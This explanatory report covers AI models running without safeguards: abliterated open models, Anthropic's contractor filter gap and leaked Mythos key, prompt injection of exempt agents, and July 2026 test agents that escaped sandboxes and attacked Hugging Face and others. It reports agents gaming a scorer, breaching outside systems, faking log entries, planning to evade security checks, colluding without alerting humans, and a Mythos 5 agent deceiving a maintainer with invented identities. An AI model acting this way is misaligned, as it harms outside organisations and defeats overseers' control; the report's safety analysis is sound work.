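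Refusal can also weaken by accident. Further training on safe answers only raised the same 8B model's compliance with dangerous biology requests from zero to 86%. A company that adapts an open model for its own product could lose much of the model's trained refusal this way.

### From compliance to harm

None of these figures measures how much harm a person could do with the answers. CBS News reports that the October benchmark records only whether a model provides the requested help, not whether anyone could use it. A fluent reply can be wrong, and even with a correct one, an attacker may still need materials, skill and time.

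Hadley separates compliance from uplift, the difference between what a model provides and what someone could assemble from ordinary public sources. A confident but false answer gives no uplift. To measure uplift in the pilot, the organisation ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded the difference between those findings and the model's responses. By this measure, about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond a web search.

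The FAR.AI formula doesn't check whether a model's answers to dangerous questions are right, because it takes accuracy from one set of questions and compliance from another. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate capability if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. Guessing also raises the score. A model that knew nothing but always complied would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right and score 0.25, not far below the 1B Llama model's 0.33. The researchers knew of no benchmark that paired realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and warned that publishing one could create a security risk.

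Refusal rates also treat all requests alike. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the July pilot, argues that the severity of a model's help matters more than how often it refuses. One complete answer about a mass-casualty weapon could be worse than many answers about petty fraud. In the pilot, 15% of responses opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a grader who read only the first sentence would count them as safe.

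Simple tests may understate the danger. In the pilot, researchers put each prompt to a model only once, in English, with no follow-up questions. A real user can ask again or seek help with a failed attempt, and Hadley argues that small amounts of help and encouragement can add up over a long conversation. He largely accepts that AI has so far made terrorists' work more efficient without transforming it. But in his view, an abliterated model suits their known preference for cheap, simple tools, and no provider can monitor its use or withdraw it.

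There is much less evidence of actual use. The October report identified one extremist chatbot but found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, according to CBS News. The organisation separately counts more than 30 public cases in which an AI system served as an operational assistant in terrorism or other mass violence. Those cases involve at least 11 tools, but it is not clear from the total how many, if any, were abliterated.

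A model that never refuses can also do useful work. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". He pointed to his company's investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Advanced closed models misclassified the investigators' requests as an attempted attack and refused them, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. He did not say that those models were abliterated, but the case shows that refusals can obstruct defenders. Benchmarks made up only of harmful requests do not measure refusals of legitimate requests.

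### Stripped models and models never trained to refuse

An abliterated model has been through safety training, but an early checkpoint may not have, so the two could behave differently even if both answer every harmful request.

Some traces of safety training may survive abliteration. The abliterated Llama model answered the request about setting up a fake charity for a terrorist organisation with "A clever and concerning plan!" and then listed 20 tactics. The word "concerning" suggests that the model still classified the request as harmful, even though it no longer tended to refuse. One reply is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat an abliterated model as equivalent to the model before safety training.

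Removing refusals can also change other behaviour. Hadley notes that abliterated models can perform worse than their originals and behave quite differently, and that the results are uncertain for the largest models. An early checkpoint could refuse less than the finished model and still be less useful to an attacker, because it may lack later training in following instructions or using tools.

The FAR.AI tests do not cover base models, because they assume a model that can hold a conversation. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that a base model might require changes to the method. A developer's helpful-only model is closer to an abliterated model, since Anthropic makes its helpful-only models by giving a production model light additional training.

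### Closed models

Nearly all these before-and-after figures come from open models, where they measure only the loss of trained refusal. The public version of a closed model may also have input and output classifiers, account checks and monitoring. A version without safeguards could therefore differ more from the public product than an abliterated model differs from its original. It may also be more capable than the models in the FAR.AI study, the newest of which date from 2024.

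CBS News reports that closed models scored similarly in the October benchmark to open models that still have their safety training, but ENTER.CO reports that the large companies' closed models did better on average. Neither comparison shows how a closed model would behave without its safeguards.

Normally, only a model's developer, or someone it gives access to, can test how differently the model behaves without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading companies rarely evaluated their models both before and after adding safeguards. The results companies did publish were often too vague to guide policy.

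Some developers have since made such comparisons, including OpenAI for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 instead isolates the effect of the filters, because the two models have the same weights.

Bowen and colleagues argue that results from testing a model only with its safeguards, or only without them, can mislead. They recommend that companies give both sets of results to approved government bodies.

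## How have people outside the developer come to use unsafeguarded versions?

The largest disclosed case of outsiders using a closed model without some of its safeguards involved contractors who were helping to improve the model. Anthropic described the case on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, which assesses how the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe and covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic began publishing these reports in February 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The August report also describes a smaller incident, in which a few contractors used the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview outside their assigned work.

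### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they blocked nothing on the vendor platforms that its contractors use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and The Next Web gives the same figures.

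A classifier normally blocks a dangerous exchange and records an alert that can lead to a closer look. Anthropic has an internal setting that turns off the blocking. This setting was also on for traffic from the vendor platforms, and it suppressed the alerts as well as the blocks, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer.

Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, so they could be searched later, but it had no record of which ones the classifiers would have flagged. This may help explain why the gap lasted so long, because a reviewer who sees no alerts cannot tell whether contractors asked nothing dangerous or the software failed to report dangerous requests.

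According to The Next Web, the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations rather than only choose between prepared answers, so they could ask about whatever they liked. The 133 million exchanges average 2,660 per person, or about eight a day for eleven months, though some people must have had far more.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its category for producing known chemical and biological weapons rather than new ones. Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have found a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

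On the vendor platforms, the filters were off and the vetting was too weak to make up for it. This was far from the system Anthropic had outlined in October 2024, in which the company would examine how trustworthy a partner was and whether its work was beneficial before granting access with adjusted safeguards. That vetting was supposed to compensate for the weaker safeguards. The outline was not binding, and it listed consistency across platforms among the problems that still needed research.

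Safety training probably still worked as a safeguard with many of the contractors, because the setting did not change the models' weights. A safety-trained model would often have refused a contractor who asked for help with a weapon. But vendors hired some contractors specifically to get past refusals.

### What the review could find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent on the platforms during the affected period for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming.

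| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other conversations | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they reportedly read, but they identified a handful of conversations with potential dual use, meaning the same information could be used for ordinary research or for a weapon.

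The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this evidence, because a malicious red-teamer could have asked real questions that looked just like the assigned test questions. If 10 of the 378 transcripts were real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have about a 43% chance of containing none of them (348/378 × 347/377 × … × 339/369). Even if the sample had included one, the reader might have taken it for a test.

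The search could also have missed conversations before any person had a chance to read them. Sonnet 5 looked for harmful content in what people wrote, but a vague question can draw a detailed answer. It may also have missed projects split into harmless-looking pieces, which a search that judged each transcript separately would not catch. Anthropic itself raises this problem when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the argument, the steps in developing a biological weapon may each look harmless and become suspicious only when read together.

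Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and the company believes serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But the average contractor had thousands of exchanges, and a determined one could have returned to the same subject every day in short conversations.

Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that some attackers may not need weeks of help. A group might be stuck on only one or a few steps, and a single conversation could then make a large difference. Whether he is right depends on what holds such groups back, since one good answer can supply a missing fact but probably not laboratory skill.

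The review is fairly good evidence that contractors did not seek help with weapons in large numbers. Among 133 million exchanges, it found only 62 high-risk transcripts that weren't explained by staff work or red-teaming. It is much weaker evidence that no careful individual misused the access, and one person could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Why Anthropic changed its February rating

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, but it had not considered that its models could give dangerous help on the vendor platforms. In its August report, Anthropic raised the February rating to low.

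The new rating corrects an assessment that had relied on a safeguard where it was not working. It does not mean that Anthropic found a victim or an attacker. The August report also raises the rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but that change followed incidents in cybersecurity tests and was unrelated to the contractors.

Anthropic also concluded that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. This is reasonable, because a company that overlooks a fault affecting 50,000 people for eleven months probably has poor ways of finding such faults, and smaller ones would be even harder to notice.

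The same report describes other failed safeguards. Anthropic had filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data. Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that a misconfiguration had disabled these filters for several generations of models without anyone noticing. In another case, an employee's AI agents worked on a sensitive computing cluster without monitoring, which Anthropic discovered only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is also mentions a bug that weakened a defence against distilled copies for a few days after the launch of Fable 5. The first two failures did not give outsiders access to a model, but in all three cases a protection was missing or weakened when people might have assumed it was working.

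The contractors needed no jailbreak to avoid the classifiers, although Anthropic assumes in a safeguards plan that people seeking help with weapons would probably need jailbreaks to get past the model's protections. Mowshowitz writes that if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that the person had found a way to use the model without them.

Nearly everything known about the gap comes from Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, has been able to request an external review of Risk Reports since 29 April 2026, but it did not request one for the August edition. Anthropic did have Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal messages, documents and code, though a developer's own model cannot replace an outside auditor. The model found the section it reviewed largely faithful, but it objected that the public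 version completely redacts an incident that would have told readers a good deal about the alignment of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Competitors may have had working filters for their contractors all along, or they may have had the same problem without anyone finding or disclosing it.

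### A key to Mythos Preview

The second incident involved fewer people but a more capable model. In a system card dated 7 April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable frontier model to date. Anthropic made the model available through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software, instead of releasing it to the public.

In April, someone outside Anthropic alerted the company to unauthorised use of its models. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model. They then used models unrelated to their assignments. The key worked for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview.

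The contractors' version of Mythos Preview had no biological classifiers that could block an answer, probably because the key worked through the vendor environment, where those classifiers were already off. There is no sign in the public accounts that the key removed the model's trained refusal, so this was probably not a helpful-only model.

Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors had been able to use the key for weeks before the company found out.

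A later article, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, mentions that unauthorised users had accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. This is probably the same incident, since both accounts involve people using the same restricted family of models without permission. The match is not certain, because the article mentions only "unauthorised users" while the Risk Report identifies contractors. A contractor could also have passed the key to someone else who then used it.

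As in the larger case, Anthropic had logs of what these users did, and Mowshowitz notes that it reviewed them before concluding that the risk was low. He agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, but he would worry more about distillation.

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks would take about 714 requests a day, or 30 an hour. A person could hardly keep that up without a simple program to send the requests. That volume should stand out in the logs, but no published account of the incident says that Anthropic found such traffic.

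### Access to a model and possession of its weights

The contractors sent requests to Mythos Preview on computers they did not control, much as a customer does. Nobody took the model's weights, and the contractors did not reach customer data or Anthropic's core networks.

This is why Anthropic could end the incident by cutting off access. Without a working key, the contractors could no longer query the model, although they could keep any answers they had already received. If they had copied the weights, they could have kept running the model on their own hardware, and Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

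If outsiders use a model that the developer is running, the developer can also read the logs to see what they asked and judge what they learned. If they steal the weights, the developer may be able to tell when the theft happened, but it has no record of what they do with the copy.

### Borrowed permissions

Outsiders might also take over something that already has permission to use a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic considered one such possibility in its August report. Some AI agents are exempt from Anthropic's classifiers and can read the open internet. An attacker could try prompt injection, placing instructions on a web page for such an agent to read and follow. The agent might then work on part of a biological weapon for the attacker.

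Anthropic thinks hijacked agents are extremely unlikely to give anyone meaningful help with weapons research. One of its arguments, described by ai.rud.is, is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents could also use them for ordinary computing work without paying, which would be easier than weapons research and would attract many more people. Anthropic knows of nobody who has done this on a significant scale, and concludes that hijacking agents is probably very difficult.

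The argument is strongest for attackers who need a lot of help. To get free computing, a thief would have to hijack agents again and again, and the owners would probably notice the cost. An attacker who needs the answer to one question might need to succeed only once. If Mowshowitz is right that a single answer can matter, the lack of a large trade in hijacked agents is less reassuring. The attacker would still have to get the answer back from the agent, and the model could refuse to give it.

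Stolen customer accounts are better documented. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key to attack that customer's own systems, data, employees or users. It caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Ordinary customers' accounts have the usual safeguards, but an attacker who stole the key of a customer with an exemption would probably get the exemption too.

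Some outsiders have the developer's permission, such as companies that run safety tests for Anthropic using pre-release models without safeguards. The Next Web reports that after several models attacked real systems in evaluations built by one such partner, Anthropic introduced requirements that partners must meet before they run these models. The danger in those incidents came from what the models did during the tests, not from misuse by the authorised testers.

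### Use before testing is complete

People can be using a model before its developer has finished measuring what it can do. Human ratings contribute to training, so contractors may work with versions that are still changing. Tests on an earlier checkpoint may then understate what the current version can do.

Anthropic's own staff use models at this stage too. Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but has not gone through the full set of tests that precedes a public release. Anthropic reviews a model before its staff begin to use it, but Mowshowitz describes this review as much shorter, with most of the evidence coming from older checkpoints. The company started with limited use of Model 2 in places where it had better controls.

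The review is shorter because full testing takes time and a developer learns a good deal from watching its own staff use a model. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that the main review should come before wide internal use, which may be the most dangerous stage. His point also applies to use by outsiders. If a key like the one the contractors obtained had worked for Model 2, they would have been using a model whose dangerous abilities Anthropic had only partly tested.

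When tests showed that Mythos 5 was much better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic kept it from general release until the safeguards were ready for Fable 5, the more restricted configuration of the same weights. Delaying the public release does not by itself protect the copies that staff, testers and contractors use in the meantime.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

The classifiers on the vendor platforms failed open, meaning that the fault let everything through. Contractors kept receiving answers, so they had no reason to report a problem. If the same mistake had made the classifiers fail closed, blocking every conversation, thousands of people would have complained on the first day.

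Anthropic also watched the contractors less closely than its customers or employees. Their traffic did not pass through the public product's working filters, as customers' traffic did, and Anthropic left their vetting to their employers. Yet many of them could converse freely with models that lacked one of the public version's safeguards. When Anthropic assessed its risks in February 2026, it overlooked the platforms they worked on.

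Missing records then made the damage harder to assess. In the case of the stolen key, Anthropic could look up what a few people had done. In the larger case, it had to use a model to search eleven months of conversations and rely on the model's judgement about which ones a person should read. Prime Intellect had no conversations of its own to search after its break-in, because it does not log requests at its endpoints.

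## What happened when models under test reached outside systems?

The incidents described so far involved people using a model without its developer's permission, but in July 2026 models themselves went beyond what their developer allowed. While OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, they got out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. By the end of the month, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had each found that models in their hacking tests had also attacked real organisations. All three testers had turned off some of the public product's safeguards.

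### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks for AI agents. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection.

OpenAI identifies two models in the attack in its technical report on the incident. One was a research model it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few staff used this model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the incident with the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the attacking agents to the research model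 and about 5% to Sol.

The agents lacked three of the public product's safeguards. OpenAI had turned off the cyber classifiers, which would have blocked the hacking that the test measures. The agents also ran without the product's system prompts, which encourage a model to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before the first carries them out. But METR understands that neither model was helpful-only, which would mean the agents still had their safety training.

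On 8 July, agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. From 11 to 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain more and more access.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one production machine. They obtained passwords and some private data, copied part of this to public pages, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the product. They used an account at another company and took over a customer's application at the cloud firm Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

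The damage could have been worse. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a different group of agents, which had been attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July, nine days after the Hugging Face intrusion began, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

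### The earlier warnings

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for at least two months. The table shows what they did and how the company responded at the time, according to its own report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent that needed online files for a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet and failed | None reported |
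| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another in the internal software service | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet and used exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face | An internal team observed notes and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
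| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked the service offline | Staff discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests |

OpenAI has no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face in May was connected to the July attack, but it acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the managers responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered.

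The first two events happened during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet and another needed a file from a protein database. A classifier that screened only the requests would have detected nothing dangerous in either task, though one that also checked the agents' actions might have caught the first attempt to reach the internet.

The response to the June alert is harder to attribute to missing safeguards. A monitoring tool flagged the activity, and the people who investigated correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run but then let the run continue.

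### Would the public product's safeguards have stopped the attack?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. Its evidence is a set of tests it ran after the incident. METR did not assess the claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of its investigation.

OpenAI found in tests that the classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers. This is expected, because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks. A classifier that blocked all of these answers would have stopped the test, and therefore the attack. The result does not show that the classifiers can distinguish the hacking OpenAI had assigned from an attack on an outside company.

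METR's investigators had the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts. The cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis until OpenAI turned them off. METR nevertheless says in a footnote that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. That would help with ordinary users of the public product, but less with vetted security firms whose versions have looser cyber filters.

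OpenAI's second piece of evidence comes from a test it built after the incident, which measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of either ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex.

These results are more informative than the classifier result, because the tasks stay the same and only the set-up around the model changes. But OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and "can drop" may describe the best case. It also does not say which models it tested. The company had shut down the research model by 25 July, and METR reports that even OpenAI's researchers could no longer use it. The figures may therefore leave out the model behind most of the attack.

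Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when many agents run at once. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack. If the reduction had applied evenly, about seven would have joined. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and one agent set up the main message board, so seven could still have done serious harm. But so few agents might never have found one another, and METR believes the group achieved things no single agent could have.

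In its third test, OpenAI ran auto-review on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. But the records cannot show what the agents would have tried next if they had been blocked in a live run. METR found that the agents frequently reasoned about how to evade automated security checks.

The records are not fully reliable either. Agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found clear signs of such faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though it and METR may be describing different logs. The faked entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the setup steps remained visible, so a monitor could still have caught the agents preparing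 them.

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning and actions mostly for internal coding. It extended this monitoring to training and testing only afterwards. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and about nine days before the 19 July alert that led to the discovery.

An alert on 10 July would have left enough time to stop the attack, but OpenAI's estimate covers only whether the system would have raised one. Preventing the attack would also have depended on what the people who received the alert did. The alert of 27 June also came in time, and staff decided not to stop the run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

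### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the work as intended. It says the agents tried to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, but METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Some of the tasks in ExploitGym appear to be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The test's creators had not meant to include any impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited.

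Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to make a false solution look genuine. They thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests or the scorer's code.

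METR's team had a model classify the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined the attack. It found that 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier test records, with many expressing both. Information about the scorer was the main reason for around 60 agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they obtained a flag, and they attacked a real company to get around that check. OpenAI had not turned one on, so the agents could have received full marks for the flags they already had.

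However, the agents were not confused about whether the attack was allowed. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea when one objected. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack joined in. A search of all the transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did.

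METR's findings are only partly independent of OpenAI's. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

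The larger weakness is that most transcripts were far too long for people to read. The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. METR caught Sol making mistakes and describing the agents' behaviour too charitably, and cannot rule out that Sol misled the investigators. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is fairly secure because it rests partly on direct quotations from several runs. The percentages for their motives are less certain because nobody had time to check the classifications in detail.

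### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs.

All six runs took place in tests that involved Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. Claude could therefore reach outside systems without breaking out of the test environment. It lacked the classifiers and monitoring of the public product, but it still had its safety training.

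The three models responded differently when they came across real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It did so in four runs, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of real data. In each run the model eventually recognised that the system was real, and in each it carried on. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
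- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
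- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is a reasonable description of the third case, in which a model with false information stopped once it understood the situation. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after it recognised a real system. Mythos 5 falls in between. Anthropic itself says the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

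Like OpenAI, Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, but it reports no tests to support this. It acknowledges that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incident dates from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either.

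Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a working internet connection, so the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance cannot be calculated from these figures.

### The British tests

AISI discovered its incident while it was happening, when its security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They ended the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the most the models could do.

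Seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of those attempts, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

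A few unusual runs could have produced much of the seemingly large gap between Mythos 5 and Sol, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI's results also cannot show how much the missing classifiers mattered, because the institute compared different models under the same conditions. To measure their effect, it would have had to run the same model with and without the classifiers.

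Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors. These include the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit rules about what the agents could do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. This situation resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but it is only part of the explanation, because agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had everything they needed.

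### Missing safeguards or misaligned models?

The three incidents had different causes, which makes it possible to narrow down what the missing safeguards contributed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards missing | Cyber classifiers, production system prompts, automatic review of actions | Classifiers and monitoring | Cyber classifiers |
| Route to the internet | Agents broke through the isolation | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
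| Relevant instructions | Use only the specified flaw | No internet access; no limits on where to look for the flag | No explicit limits on internet use |
| Time until the tester found out | Nine days | About three months | Up to three days |

One explanation is that the developers removed the safeguards that normally prevent such behaviour. Classifiers that block hacking would probably have interrupted all three incidents at some point. OpenAI's experiments with its product prompts also suggest that the same model behaves much better in a different setting.

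The other explanation is that training had given the models a tendency to go out of bounds, and weak isolation let them act on it. OpenAI's own analysis of past training runs that had contributed to the research model supports this. It found that the model probed its surroundings more and more as training went on. When this helped an agent finish a task, the agent received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

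Weak isolation also helped create the tendency. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could exchange notes and reach the internet through the software service, so the model could learn that breaking the rules worked. Better isolation in May might have prevented some of the misalignment that appeared in July, as well as the escape.

Sol took part in the attack alongside the research model, although it had been given the training of a public product. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model used material left behind by the earlier ones to regain administrator access to the company's systems. That model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, from another developer, also had their safety training. Trained behaviour alone was not a sufficient safeguard in any of these cases.

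Whether the missing safeguards would only have hidden the problem depends on the safeguard. A classifier or an automatic reviewer stops an action after the model has attempted it, so the model's tendency to attempt it remains and can reappear wherever the filter is off. A system prompt can change what the model attempts, and one that reliably keeps the model within bounds makes it safer in that setting, even though the weights are the same. The prompt has no effect where developers leave it out, which in July included OpenAI's most dangerous tests.

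The evidence suggests that missing safeguards explain why little stopped the models, but that training and impossible tasks better explain why OpenAI's agents tried to get out at all. In Anthropic's case, the false information about the internet is more to blame, at least until the models recognised that their targets were real.

METR has called for further investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has published its own answers to the first question, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. No outsider has yet repeated OpenAI's comparison of test and product settings. A convincing repeat would run the same model on the same impossible tasks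 in a sealed environment, add one safeguard at a time, and let the agents respond when something blocked them.

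## What is lost when a model is copied?

OpenAI could shut down the research model that attacked Hugging Face because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. It could not have shut down a copy on somebody else's computers.

Someone can copy a model either by obtaining its weights, which gives them the original model itself, or by distillation, which produces an imitation from the model's answers alone.

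### Copied weights

The software needed to run copied weights is mostly free. Requests to the copy bypass the developer's classifiers, and the developer has no user account to close or logs to read. The classifiers are stored in separate files, so a thief might not obtain them, and one who did could leave them off.

The developer also loses the ability to correct its mistakes. When Anthropic retrains a classifier to stop a new jailbreak, the fix protects every endpoint that uses it, but a copy stays as it was on the day somebody made it. If later tests show the model is more dangerous than its developer believed, the developer can withdraw its own version, but the copies will keep working. A legal demand can take down a download page, but it doesn't delete the files people have already saved.

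A copied model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can remove them, as somebody had done with the altered DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect. Free tools can do this to a small model in minutes, according to CBS News.

Hardware still limits who can use a copy. A small model can run on a laptop, but the largest need data-centre equipment, which a thief would have to own or rent. Governments, companies and well-funded criminals would therefore probably be the first to benefit from stolen frontier weights.

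### Leaks so far

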